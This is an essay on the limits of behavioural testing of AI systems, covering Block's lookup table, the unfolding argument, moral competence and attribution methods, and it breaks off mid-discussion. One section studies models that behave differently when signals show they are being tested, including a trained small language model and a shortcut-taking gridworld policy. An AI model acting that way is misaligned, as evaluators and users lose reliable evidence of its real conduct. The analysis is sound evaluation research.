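Block improves Turing's test before attacking it, because human judges are too easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges may also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical. Block therefore removes the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the disposition to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", including remarks that nobody ever makes. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" can be defined without circularity.

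Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. A wire can carry only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Suppose programmers list all of them and store those in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and sends the next reply recorded there. Its answers stay sensible for the full hour, whatever the person types. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists this machine in its glossary under its usual nickname, Blockhead.

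In Block's view the machine has no intelligence. The programmers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible, and the machine only looks things up. If that is right, a disposition to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Block concludes that two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour, yet only one could be intelligent, because they process information differently. He calls this view psychologism. The Martians are not a counterexample, because they do process information, though in an unfamiliar way, whereas the machine plays back recordings.

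The argument does not depend on hyperintensional metaphysics, because a lookup table and a person who would give the same replies differ in the same ordinary way as Ruth and Ivan do.

In principle, a table could also copy a language model exactly. It would list every prompt up to some length, with the scores the model assigns to each possible next token, and then apply the model's own selection rule. The table would match the model even on questions about this morning's news, although it was compiled in advance. A model with fixed weights has information about that news only if the prompt contains it, and the table has an entry for that prompt too.

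### How big the table would be

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of exactly 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁰, so every atom would have to store nearly a hundred trillion entries. Each additional token multiplies the total by 50,000. Even the prompts of three tokens would need 125 trillion entries.

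The machine would also be too slow. Checking a billion entries a second, it would need about 10⁸⁵ seconds to go through the list, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A good index would make the search unnecessary, but signals would still have to cross a store needing more matter than the observable universe contains.

These figures show that no real machine could store a separate answer to every 20-token prompt. A model that fits on real computers and replies sensibly to a wide range of such prompts must use the same parts to answer many different ones. A long, unpredictable conversation is therefore good evidence that the system is not a simple lookup table, but weaker evidence of how it does work. It might use general reasoning, but it might also combine a large stock of memorised passages with rules for adapting them, or follow rough rules that fail in unusual cases.

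The objection that a table would be too large doesn't apply to one that only has to pass a known test. An exam with a thousand questions needs a thousand entries, which would fit easily on a phone. A small table can therefore be test-equivalent to an excellent model, and it has to be very large only if it must also give good answers to unforeseen questions.

Block replies to the size objection that the machine need only be logically possible, not feasible or even compatible with the laws of nature, because behaviourists generally offered their view as an analysis of what mental words mean. Even an imaginary machine that replied sensibly without intelligence would show that "intelligent" does not mean "disposed to reply sensibly", just as an imaginary animal with a heart but no kidneys would show that "has a heart" does not mean "has kidneys".

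This reply is sound, but a behaviourist can still deny that the machine lacks intelligence, because our judgements about small devices may be a poor guide to a machine bigger than the universe. However, the independence of the table's entries also supports Block's verdict. Changing the stored answer to "What is 3 + 4?" would not change the answer to "What is 4 + 3?", because nothing in the machine connects the two. A person who understands addition has something that produces both answers, and it seems reasonable to count that as part of understanding.

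Choi tries to measure this difference. The intelligence density of a system is log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description. Two outputs are independent if neither helps predict the other. In Choi's example, a table of 100-word conversations in a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The density of a short multiplication program keeps rising as the numbers get longer, because the program stays the same size while the number of possible outputs grows.

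Although Choi presents the definition as operational, it does not define intelligence by outputs alone. Two systems with the same outputs can get different scores because C describes the system itself, so the definition supports Block's view of the lookup table. Choi also accepts the odd consequence that a circuit built to add fixed-width numbers correctly does not know addition, because wider numbers would need more hardware.

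### Konigsberg's comparison with psychology

Konigsberg argues that AI evaluation today is where psychology was before the late 1950s. Following John B. Watson's manifesto of 1913, behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence and left internal processes out of their science. This made some familiar facts hard to explain. For example, children who have just learned the made-up word "wug" will call two of them "wugs", although they have never heard the plural. An observer can record this, but explaining it means attributing a rule to the child. Psychologists later began to propose such internal processes and test them by their effects. Konigsberg wants evaluators to do the same, and to ask for evidence about a model's internal processes before they say that it reasons or understands.

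The central argument starts from the set M(o) of mechanisms that could have produced an output o. A model might solve a mathematical problem by breaking it into parts, by recalling a nearly identical problem from its training data, or by picking up a clue in the wording. An evaluator who sees only o cannot tell which mechanism the model used. If only some of these mechanisms count as reasoning, then o alone cannot justify saying that the model reasoned.

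This argument shows less than Konigsberg wants, because an evaluator can ask further questions. In Konigsberg's main example, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. The researchers changed the inputs and read the outputs, which is a behavioural test, although Konigsberg says that they had moved beyond the behavioural framework. The new questions separated two kinds of mechanism that the original questions had not. Psychologists, too, inferred much of what they know about mental processes from what people did and how long they took. The argument has its full force only for behaviour-equivalent systems, where further questions never rule out any of the possible mechanisms.

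What the evaluator is claiming also matters. "GPT-4 scores 86 per cent on MMLU", a test covering 57 academic subjects, is a claim about performance, and an evaluator can establish it without looking inside GPT-4. Konigsberg accepts that behavioural evaluation is enough to show whether a system performs a task reliably in the conditions of the test.

Claims about new conditions are different, because knowing a system's process helps to predict its outputs. A diagnostic tool that works out what symptoms mean in combination is more likely to handle an unfamiliar combination correctly than one that matches patients to past cases. This prediction is still about outputs, though, so trials with unfamiliar cases would test it directly.

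The process becomes part of the claim only when someone says that the tool reasons or understands, and even that is open to dispute. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a human to an implicit grasp of the language, however different its internal mechanisms. Konigsberg relies on Block's lookup table to counter such views and offers little else to readers whom it does not persuade.

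Konigsberg has a better answer to Turing's point about other people. When someone says they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system like ours, that they learned the word "pain" through being hurt, and that they belong to a species in which pain helps survival. We have none of this supporting evidence when a machine says the same thing. Chater and Myers similarly concede that people trust each other partly because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history.

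### Consciousness and the unfolding argument

Some theories of consciousness say that what a system experiences depends on how its parts affect each other, and in particular on feedback. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support such theories. Their unfolding argument begins with a recurrent network, which is a network with feedback. At each step t, its hidden units take an input xₜ together with their own previous state:

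hₜ = σ(W_H hₜ₋₁ + W_I xₜ), with output oₜ = W_T hₜ.

Here the Ws are weights and σ is the simple rule each unit applies to its total. For any fixed number of steps, an engineer can remove the loop by making a separate copy of the hidden units for each step and connecting each copy to the next. The resulting network is feed-forward, meaning that signals only travel onwards, but it gives exactly the same outputs over those steps. For some simple tasks, such as telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, it is easy to build two matching networks, one with the loop and one without.

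The outputs could include reports such as "I see red". If scientists learn about experience from reports, they must draw the same conclusion about both networks. A theory on which only the recurrent network is conscious then contradicts the other network's reports. Its defenders can dismiss those reports, but then they need a reason to trust the recurrent network's identical ones.

Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, discusses a more general version by Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel and argues that it does not refute one family of theories. Suppose two tollbooth circuits step through the same cycle of eight states, and only one uses feedback. One circuit may store a state as 100 where the other stores it as 111, but both codes have the same role in the cycle. A theory based only on these roles makes the same prediction about both circuits, so swapping one for the other does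 not refute it. Integrated information theory is based on the causal structure that realises the roles, so it makes different predictions and remains vulnerable to the argument.

This escape has a drawback, because Ganesh's argument requires that systems with matching outputs always have matching roles inside them. Block's table would then have the same roles inside it as the person whose conversation it reproduces, at least for the hour it covers, and the theory would have to treat the two alike.

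Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, take the opposite view. A lookup table and a recurrent system can produce the same outputs, so if consciousness depends on internal structure, matching outputs cannot settle whether both are conscious. They propose intervening on a system's parts to reveal its organisation. Such interventions could establish that one network has feedback and the other does not, but not that feedback makes a difference to experience, which is the step Doerig and colleagues questioned.

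In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels at which consciousness might depend on a system's organisation, from its behaviour to its relations with its environment. They calculate illustrative probabilities that current language models are capable of consciousness, ranging from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Much of that range comes from disagreement about which level matters, and they warn against reading it as an empirical estimate.

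### The right answer for the right reason

A corrupt minister who taxes sugary drinks to help a spouse's company introduces a good policy for a bad reason. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities apply to language models the old distinction between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reason. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the proposal and includes comments from the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, but says that future ones might.

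The main worry is the facsimile problem, which papers explain in different ways. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the difficulty is telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a model that imitates the form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the problem is that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning shown in the answer. These versions call for different evidence. A model without stable commitments should contradict itself if an evaluator varies the questions enough, but a model whose internal process merely has the wrong structure might never do so.

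Haas and colleagues propose testing models on problems they cannot have seen before and repeating each problem in different words and formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it asked for a brief reply. They also propose changing the details. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, so a competent model's verdict should take the party into account, but it should not change with whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Moral norms also differ between cultures, a difficulty that Haas and colleagues do not expect clever questions to overcome.

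Asking a model for its reasons cannot replace such tests. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that, regardless of size, they overwhelmingly justified their choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development. Some models gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose.

Haas and colleagues propose behavioural tests, which are good at catching a model that responds to the wrong features of a case. Two assistants might both refuse to help with a fraud, one because the fraud would hurt its victim and the other because the people who rated its answers in training would have disapproved. An evaluator could tell them apart by requesting something harmful that those raters tended to approve of. If disapproval and harm coincided in every possible prompt, no such request would exist. The assistants could then be behaviour-equivalent, and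 no victim would be worse off for meeting the second one. Anyone who still wanted to give moral credit only to the first would need evidence from inside the models. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models but cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on the considerations that matter morally.

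## Proofs: what tests of outputs can and cannot separate

If the two assistants that refuse to help with a fraud respond identically to every possible prompt, no series of prompts can tell them apart. The proof is short, and it is useful even if the result seems obvious, because it shows what a tester would have to do differently to distinguish them.

### Why questions cannot separate equivalent models

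Suppose models A and B have the same input-output function, and a tester exchanges messages with one of them without knowing which. In each round she chooses a message by any rule, including a random one, and records the output. Her transcript is the list of messages and outputs so far. Let f(y | t, x) be the probability that the model gives output y when message x follows transcript t. This probability depends on t because a chatbot's reply may depend on the whole conversation. Since A and B have the same input-output function, f is the same for both.

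The claim is that, after any number of rounds, each possible transcript is as probable with A as with B. The proof is by induction. Before the first round the transcript is empty whichever model is in use, so the claim holds for zero rounds. Now suppose it holds for k rounds. Take any transcript t of that length and add a message x and an output y. The probability of the longer transcript is

P(t, x, y) = P(t) × q(x | t) × f(y | t, x),

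where q(x | t) is the probability that the tester sends x after seeing t. P(t) is the same for both models because the claim holds for k rounds. The tester has only t to go on, so q(x | t) is the same as well, and f is the same by assumption. The product is therefore the same, which proves the claim for k + 1 rounds and, by repetition, for any number.

The tester's verdict depends only on her transcript and perhaps another coin toss, so each verdict has the same probability whichever model is in use. If she names A 90 per cent of the time when A is in use, she also names A 90 per cent of the time when B is in use. Choosing each message based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers, and therefore her choices, have the same probabilities with either model.

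Background knowledge doesn't change this. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of A against B after a test are the prior odds multiplied by P(t | A) / P(t | B), and this ratio is always 1. If someone has good reason, from knowing how the assistants were trained, to think it 70 per cent likely that she is talking to the one that cares about victims, she should still think so after a year of questions, with the same 70 per cent confidence.

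The converse also holds. If two models are not behaviour-equivalent, then after some exchange and some next message, they give a particular output with different probabilities. A tester who repeats that exchange and message from a fresh start often enough can separate the models. If one model refuses a request 1 per cent of the time and another refuses it 3 per cent of the time, a thousand repetitions will produce about 10 refusals from the first and 30 from the second. In practice, the hard part is finding a request on which the models differ.

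### What counts as an output

The proof works whatever y stands for, such as the final answer alone or the answer together with its probability and the time it took. If two models match on the fuller record, they match on every part of it, but they can match on one part and differ on another. Adding something to the output can therefore split a group of equivalent models but never merge two groups.

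Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to answering "yes" to a question, and another assigns 0.6. If both models always output their most probable answer, both will say "yes" every time, but a tester who can see the probabilities can tell the models apart with one query. If the models instead sample their answers from these probabilities, the probabilities are already part of the input-output function, and a tester who can't see them can estimate them by repeating the question and counting the answers.

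Raw scores can distinguish even models that match in every probability. Language models usually turn a score s for each token into a probability by calculating eˢ and dividing it by the sum of these values over all tokens. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by e⁵, so the probabilities stay the same.

If Ruth and Ivan were computer programs, timing would separate them. To square 1,000, Ruth would perform one multiplication and Ivan would perform 999 additions. They would be behaviour-equivalent if only the answer counts as output, but probably not if the time taken also counts. A programmer could restore the equivalence by making the faster program wait, and the proof would then apply to both answers and times.

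The induction would still work if internal activations counted as outputs, because an experimenter cannot use recordings to tell apart two systems that agree on every recording the experimenter can make. But the test would no longer be behavioural in any useful sense.

### A pair that matches at one delay

He and colleagues built two small networks that illustrate this exactly. Each has four units, which are either on or off and all update at once. In the recurrent network, every unit receives signals from the other three and computes their parity, so it should turn on if an odd number of them are on, and off otherwise. The four units do this correctly with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit turns on or off at random, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with a probability of about 0.697.

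An experimenter sets unit 1 as the input, lets the network update twice, and reads the output from one unit. That unit is unit 1 again in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

The two outputs have the same probabilities, and a little algebra shows why. Write +1 for a unit that is off and −1 for one that is on, so that the parity of three units is the product of their values. Let S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ be the starting values. Each update also multiplies a unit's value by a noise factor Z, which is +1 if the unit computes correctly and −1 if it makes a mistake. After one update of the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 have the values

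Z₂S₁S₃S₄, Z₃S₁S₂S₄ and Z₄S₁S₂S₃.

At the second update, unit 1 multiplies these three values together with its own noise factor, Z₁. S₂, S₃ and S₄ each appear twice in the product, so they cancel, because (−1)² = 1. S₁ appears three times, which leaves one S₁. The output is therefore Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄S₁, the input multiplied by noise.

A unit that is correct with probability p has an average noise factor of 2p − 1. For the four units these averages are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is about 0.155. The chain has two copying steps, each with an average noise factor of about 0.394, and their product is also about 0.155. He and colleagues chose the chain's copying probability to make the match exact. Both networks return the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8 per cent, from each of the 16 possible starting states.

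The networks differ in their integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness that Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out in mathematical form. It measures how far a system's effects on itself depend on the system as a whole and not on separate parts. Roughly, one considers every way of cutting the system's connections, finds the least damaging cut, and calculates how much of the system's power over its own past and next states the cut destroys. The first unit of the chain receives no signals, so cutting everything that leads into it changes nothing, and the chain's integrated information is 0. In the recurrent network, the cut that counts removes all three inputs of the least reliable unit, which then behaves like a coin toss. The loss is

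0.440 × log₂(0.78 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits,

where 0.440 is the probability that all four units compute correctly. Many scientists doubt that this quantity has anything to do with consciousness, but it is a definite property of how a network is organised, which is all the example needs.

Trials that set the input and read the output after two updates give no evidence about which network is in use, and they cannot narrow down its integrated information. A valid 95 per cent interval for that quantity must include 0.28 at least 95 per cent of the time when the network is recurrent, and 0 at least 95 per cent of the time when it is the chain. Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, the interval must include both values at least 90 per cent of the time. Its average width is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25 bits, however many trials the experimenter runs.

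Reading unit 2 after the first update can distinguish the two networks. In the chain, that unit copies the input. In the recurrent network, it also depends on units 3 and 4, and tends to take the opposite value to the input if exactly one of them was on. If the starting states are equally common and the sensor gives a wrong reading in 10 per cent of trials, then when the recurrent network is in use, each trial adds about 0.17 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

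The experimenter could also separate the networks without looking at interior units, by reading the output at a different time. After one update, unit 1 of the recurrent network holds the parity of units 2, 3 and 4, and the input has not affected it. Unit 2 of the chain, the corresponding output at that delay, has already copied the input. From some starting states, the probability that the output is on differs between the networks by 0.477. After three updates, with unit 4 as the chain's output, the largest difference is 0.074. The differences all vanish only at two updates.

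He and colleagues prove that any recurrent network has a feed-forward twin at any one chosen delay, which makes the unfolding argument exact for noisy networks. To match a network of n units after T updates, the twin needs n(T + 1) units. No finite feed-forward twin could match the parity network at every delay, because a feed-forward network keeps no trace of a signal that has left its last unit, while the parity network still returns its input slightly more than half the time after any even number of updates. The two networks are therefore behaviour-equivalent only if "output" means the output at the chosen moment.

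### Finite tests and models that respond to being tested

Evaluators of language models usually face a different problem, because the models they need to tell apart may agree only on the test prompts. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about this case for alignment, meaning whether a system's conduct and goals match what people intend. The theorem covers models whose behaviour may depend on signs that they are being tested.

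The theorem treats each hypothesis about a model's alignment as specifying completely how the model would act in any interaction. It assumes that the evaluator observes only finitely many interactions, and that the model's actions may depend on a signal z that carries some information about whether the model is being evaluated, such as a standard opening to the prompt. It also assumes that at least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every observed interaction but different behaviour in some other interaction. No test confined to the observed interactions can then establish which of these hypotheses is true.

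The proof resembles the induction above. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the model's responses, this time averaged over the values of z that occur during evaluation. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so the transcripts have the same distribution.

This is correct, but the conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption, since a test cannot separate two hypotheses that agree on everything in it. The signal is not necessary. The doubling rule and the circle rule agree on the inputs 1 to 5 and differ at 6, although neither depends on whether anyone is testing it.

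The assumption can also fail if the evaluator knows enough about the possible rules. The circle rule is a polynomial of degree 4, and five points determine such a polynomial. An evaluator who knew in advance that the rule was a polynomial of degree 4 or less could therefore rule out every alternative by testing the inputs 1 to 5. Nobody has a comparable restriction for large language models. Glukhov (2026) argues more generally in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* that testing individual inputs can refute the claim that two trained models have the same input-output function but cannot establish it.

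Santos-Grueiro's theorem is therefore about test-equivalence. The two hypotheses differ in some possible interaction, and an evaluator who tried it could discover which was true. In a simulation from the same paper, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and blue guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout. One policy always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Across 100,000 test episodes, the first policy failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the rates were 0.024 and 48.381 per cent, so a few dozen such episodes would have been enough to tell the policies apart. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to demonstrate that behaviour can depend on whether the prompt signals an evaluation.

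The signal adds a reason to expect that the missing inputs are the important ones. An evaluator who doubles the size of a benchmark but gives every new question the same recognisable format may never reach the prompts on which the model behaves differently. She can remove the signal if it is a phrase in the prompt, but this is harder if the signal is something like the absence of a real customer with a long order history.

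Santos-Grueiro also derives a more encouraging result. Let Z be everything the model observes, and let R record whether the setting is a test or real use, with each equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

For example, if one could guess the setting correctly from the model's observations only 55 per cent of the time, the mutual information would be about 0.005 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). V could then be at most 0.1, so an action that occurred in 2 per cent of tests could occur in at most 12 per cent of real cases.

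The bound is a precise version of the common advice that tests should resemble real use. But Z includes the whole prompt, so ordinary differences in subject matter also reveal the setting and weaken the bound. And because V concerns overall frequencies, a disastrous action could still occur in one conversation out of a thousand even when V is small.

### Explanations that ignore the inside by design

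An explanation of a model's output may not depend on the model's internal grounds, even with access to its weights. Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a picture or the entries on a loan application. Some widely used attribution methods are designed to give the same explanation for any two networks that produce the same output for every input.

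Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this a requirement and called it implementation invariance. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, an attribution method must give them identical attributions, however differently they are built. Their own method, integrated gradients, meets the requirement. It compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from one to the other. At each point it measures how fast the output F changes with each input feature, and it adds up the results:

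attribution to feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Only F appears in the formula, and behaviour-equivalent networks have the same F.

Consider two networks that return the smaller of two numbers:

- the first computes x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂);
- the second computes x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁).

On the input (1, 3), the first network starts with 1 and subtracts nothing, because its internal unit is at 0. The second starts with 3 and subtracts 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). All along that line, the first number is the smaller one, so the output depends on it alone. The method therefore gives the first number all the credit for the output of 1 in both networks, although the second network computes that output by starting from the second number.

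Sundararajan and colleagues had two reasons for wanting this. They understand attribution as assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, a task that makes no reference to how the network is built. They also point out that a network may have more adjustable weights than it needs to represent a function. Training could then arrive at either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending for instance on its random starting values, and it would be undesirable for the explanation to change as a result. If a bank replaced its loan model with a behaviour-equivalent one, a rejected applicant might reasonably expect the same explanation.

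Glukhov describes a common source of this redundancy. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. If an explanation varied between these arrangements, the variation would reflect only how the units happened to be numbered.

The axiom of implementation invariance covers much more than the renumbering in this example, where it looks like common sense. The two networks for finding the smaller number are not rearrangements of each other, and neither are Ruth's method and Ivan's. Under the axiom, all these differences are equally irrelevant. That is reasonable if the question is which inputs mattered to the output, but it rules out explaining how the network used them.

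Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two earlier attribution methods, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, violate the axiom because they can give different attributions to networks with the same function. Both methods pass credit backwards through the layers by a rule that does not always obey the chain rule of calculus, so the attributions can depend on which layers compute the function. This dependence does not make them good guides to a network's mechanism, because their attributions may also vary with details that make no difference to how the network works.

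Implementation invariance doesn't single out one correct attribution either. A method based on the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the features could change, also satisfies the axiom, but for the smaller of 1 and 3 it gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method's result over the other's seems "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet a longer list of axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the uniqueness claim by using different axioms. Integrated gradients still can't detect internal grounds, which follows from its formula alone.

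Integrated gradients is normally run with access to the network, because software can then calculate the gradients quickly. In principle, a tester could estimate them from outputs by changing one input feature slightly and measuring how much F changes. She could therefore obtain all the information the attributions contain about the network from its behaviour.

Two language models that give the same output for every possible text may still receive different attributions from integrated gradients. The method works on the lists of numbers by which a network represents tokens, and the straight line from the baseline passes through lists that correspond to no token. The two models' outputs may differ on those lists. This doesn't violate the axiom, which applies only to networks that give the same output for every input on which F is defined.

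*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to inputs that influence one another. For example, if a model makes predictions from gene activity and one gene regulates another, the extended method can credit the first gene with effects that pass through the second. It needs a diagram of the causal relations and a second model to estimate their strength, and it satisfies implementation invariance only if both meet certain conditions. This additional information is about the genes, not the inside of the network that makes the prediction.

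### Recovering a world model from a policy

Outputs cannot separate behaviour-equivalent models, but they can reveal much about what such models have in common. Several theorems show that an agent good enough at a wide range of tasks must encode a model of its environment, and that anyone who can observe its choices can recover that model. The theorems are about the agent's policy, which is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

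Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, of Google DeepMind, proved one such result in 2024. An agent that keeps choosing nearly the best action under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent always chooses the best action, the model is exact. In 2025 Richens and other colleagues proved a related theorem for agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent succeeds at nearly the best possible rate on all goals up to a certain length, its policy is enough to estimate the probability of each change that an action can bring about. The estimates improve as the goals get longer and the agent performs better.

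The proof of the second theorem relies on making the agent choose between bets. A lever opens a gate with probability p each time the agent pulls it. The agent must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 100 times. The left button wins if the gate opens at most k times, and the right button wins if it opens more than k times. An agent that always maximises its chance of success presses the button that is more likely to win.

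Suppose p is 0.3. When k is 29, the gate is more likely than not to open more than 29 times, so the agent presses the right button. When k is 30, it presses the left one. An observer who doesn't know p can try different values of k, find that the agent switches at 30, and estimate p as 30/100. If the agent always picks the better bet, the switching point is within 1 of 100p, so the estimate is within 0.01 of p. A bet on 1,000 pulls would reduce the maximum error to 0.001. A less capable agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are almost equally good, which makes the estimate less accurate but still informative.

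The observer never looks inside the agent or asks it for a probability. If the goal counts as part of the input, the whole procedure is a behavioural test. By the induction proof, it must then give the same results, such as an estimate of 0.30, for any two behaviour-equivalent agents.

One of the two agents might store the number 0.3 and use it to calculate the better bet each time. The other might be a lookup table that lists a button for every goal, with no entry for the gate's probability. The observer would recover the same model of the gate from both. The theorems establish that someone could work out this model from the agent's choices, but not that any part of the agent represents the gate or that the agent consults a model when it acts.

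Whether both agents "have a world model" depends on which of these things the phrase means. If it means that an accurate model can be recovered from the policy, then behaviour-equivalent agents either both have one or both lack one, and outputs can show which. This conclusion is substantial because it rules out an agent that does well on all these bets while its policy carries no information about the gate. If the phrase means a component that the agent uses to predict what will happen, one agent may have a world model while the other lacks one. Changing the stored 0.3 to 0.6 would alter the first agent's bets for many values of k at once, whereas each entry in the lookup table, as in Block's machine, can be changed without affecting the others.

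## Behavioural experiments: varied inputs, response times and errors

The agent that stores the number 0.3 and the agent that uses a lookup table agree on every bet, so no bet can distinguish them. But most models that evaluators need to compare agree only on the inputs someone has tried, so well-chosen new inputs can distinguish them.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise ripe tomatoes, using pictures in which every ripe tomato is on a wooden table and every unripe one is on a steel tray. The classifier gets all these pictures right, but it could be responding to either the tomato or the background. More pictures with the same setup would not help, because both explanations predict the same answers for all of them. The evaluator needs pictures in which the intended cue and the shortcut conflict, such as a ripe tomato on a steel tray.

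| Picture | Responds to the tomato | Responds to the background | Says "ripe" if either cue is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, on wood | ripe | ripe | ripe |
| Unripe, on steel | unripe | unripe | unripe |
| Unripe, on wood | unripe | ripe | ripe |
| Ripe, on steel | ripe | unripe | ripe |

Telling the three classifiers apart takes two kinds of conflict. An unripe tomato on wood separates the first classifier from the other two, but only a ripe tomato on steel separates the second from the third.

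Such tests rule candidates out, but they don't prove the remaining one correct. A classifier that gets all four kinds of picture right may still be responding to redness. To find out, the evaluator would need to test it on a variety of tomato that stays green when ripe. Investigators use the same method when they replay a real incident with one detail changed.

### How many changes are needed

An evaluator without a list of candidates can vary the inputs systematically instead. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, prove how many changes this takes for one family of systems. Each system in the family receives some positive numbers and reports another. With two inputs, the output is

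y = k · x₁ᵃ · x₂ᵇ,

where k is a constant. The exponents a and b measure how strongly the output depends on each input, and an exponent of 0 means that the system ignores that input.

Suppose one system has the exponents (a, b) = (1, 0), so it uses only x₁, and another has (0, 1), so it uses only x₂. Doubling both inputs doesn't distinguish the systems, because it multiplies each output by 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, which is 2 in both cases. Multiplying both inputs by 1,000 doesn't distinguish them either, because both outputs grow by a factor of 1,000. Doubling x₁ alone does, because the first system's output doubles and the second's stays the same.

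Doubling x₁ alone shows a but not b, so it could not distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 1). Doubling both inputs shows a + b, so the two experiments together determine both exponents. For example, if doubling x₁ multiplies the output by 2 and doubling both inputs multiplies it by 8, then a = 1 and a + b = 3, so b = 2.

The general result follows by taking logarithms. If an experimenter multiplies the n inputs by c₁, …, cₙ and the output changes by a factor r, then

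log r = θ₁ log c₁ + … + θₙ log cₙ,

where the θs are the exponents. Each experiment gives one linear equation in n unknowns. At least n experiments are therefore necessary to find all the exponents, and n are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. The paper's title applies to this task of learning about every input. By the same theorem, a single experiment that changes only x₁ is enough to show whether a system in this family uses x₁.

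Khanbayov and colleagues prove that each such change multiplies the output by the same factor, whatever the starting values, only in systems of this family. In a system that adds its inputs, the factor depends on the starting values. Doubling x₁ from 1 to 2 multiplies the sum by 1.5 if x₂ is 1, but by only 1.1 if x₂ is 9. An evaluator can check whether a system belongs to the family by predicting the result of a change she has not yet tried. If the exponents are 1 and 2, for example, tripling x₂ should multiply the output by 9. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, similarly proposes that a model of a person should respond to new changes in the environment as the person does.

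No set of experiments of this kind can separate two systems with the same exponents. One program might multiply x₁ by x₂, while another adds their logarithms and converts the result back. Both have the exponents (1, 1). If they also have the same constant k, they are behaviour-equivalent and the proof in the previous section applies. If their constants differ, their outputs will differ, although the ratios will not.

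### Three models and a ruler

Khanbayov and colleagues applied the theorem to models that take video and text. The videos showed a droplet falling past a ruler, and the models had to report its speed. The correct calculation multiplies three quantities: the distance the droplet moves on the screen between frames, the real length each pixel represents, and the frame rate. A model that does this has the exponents (1, 1, 1).

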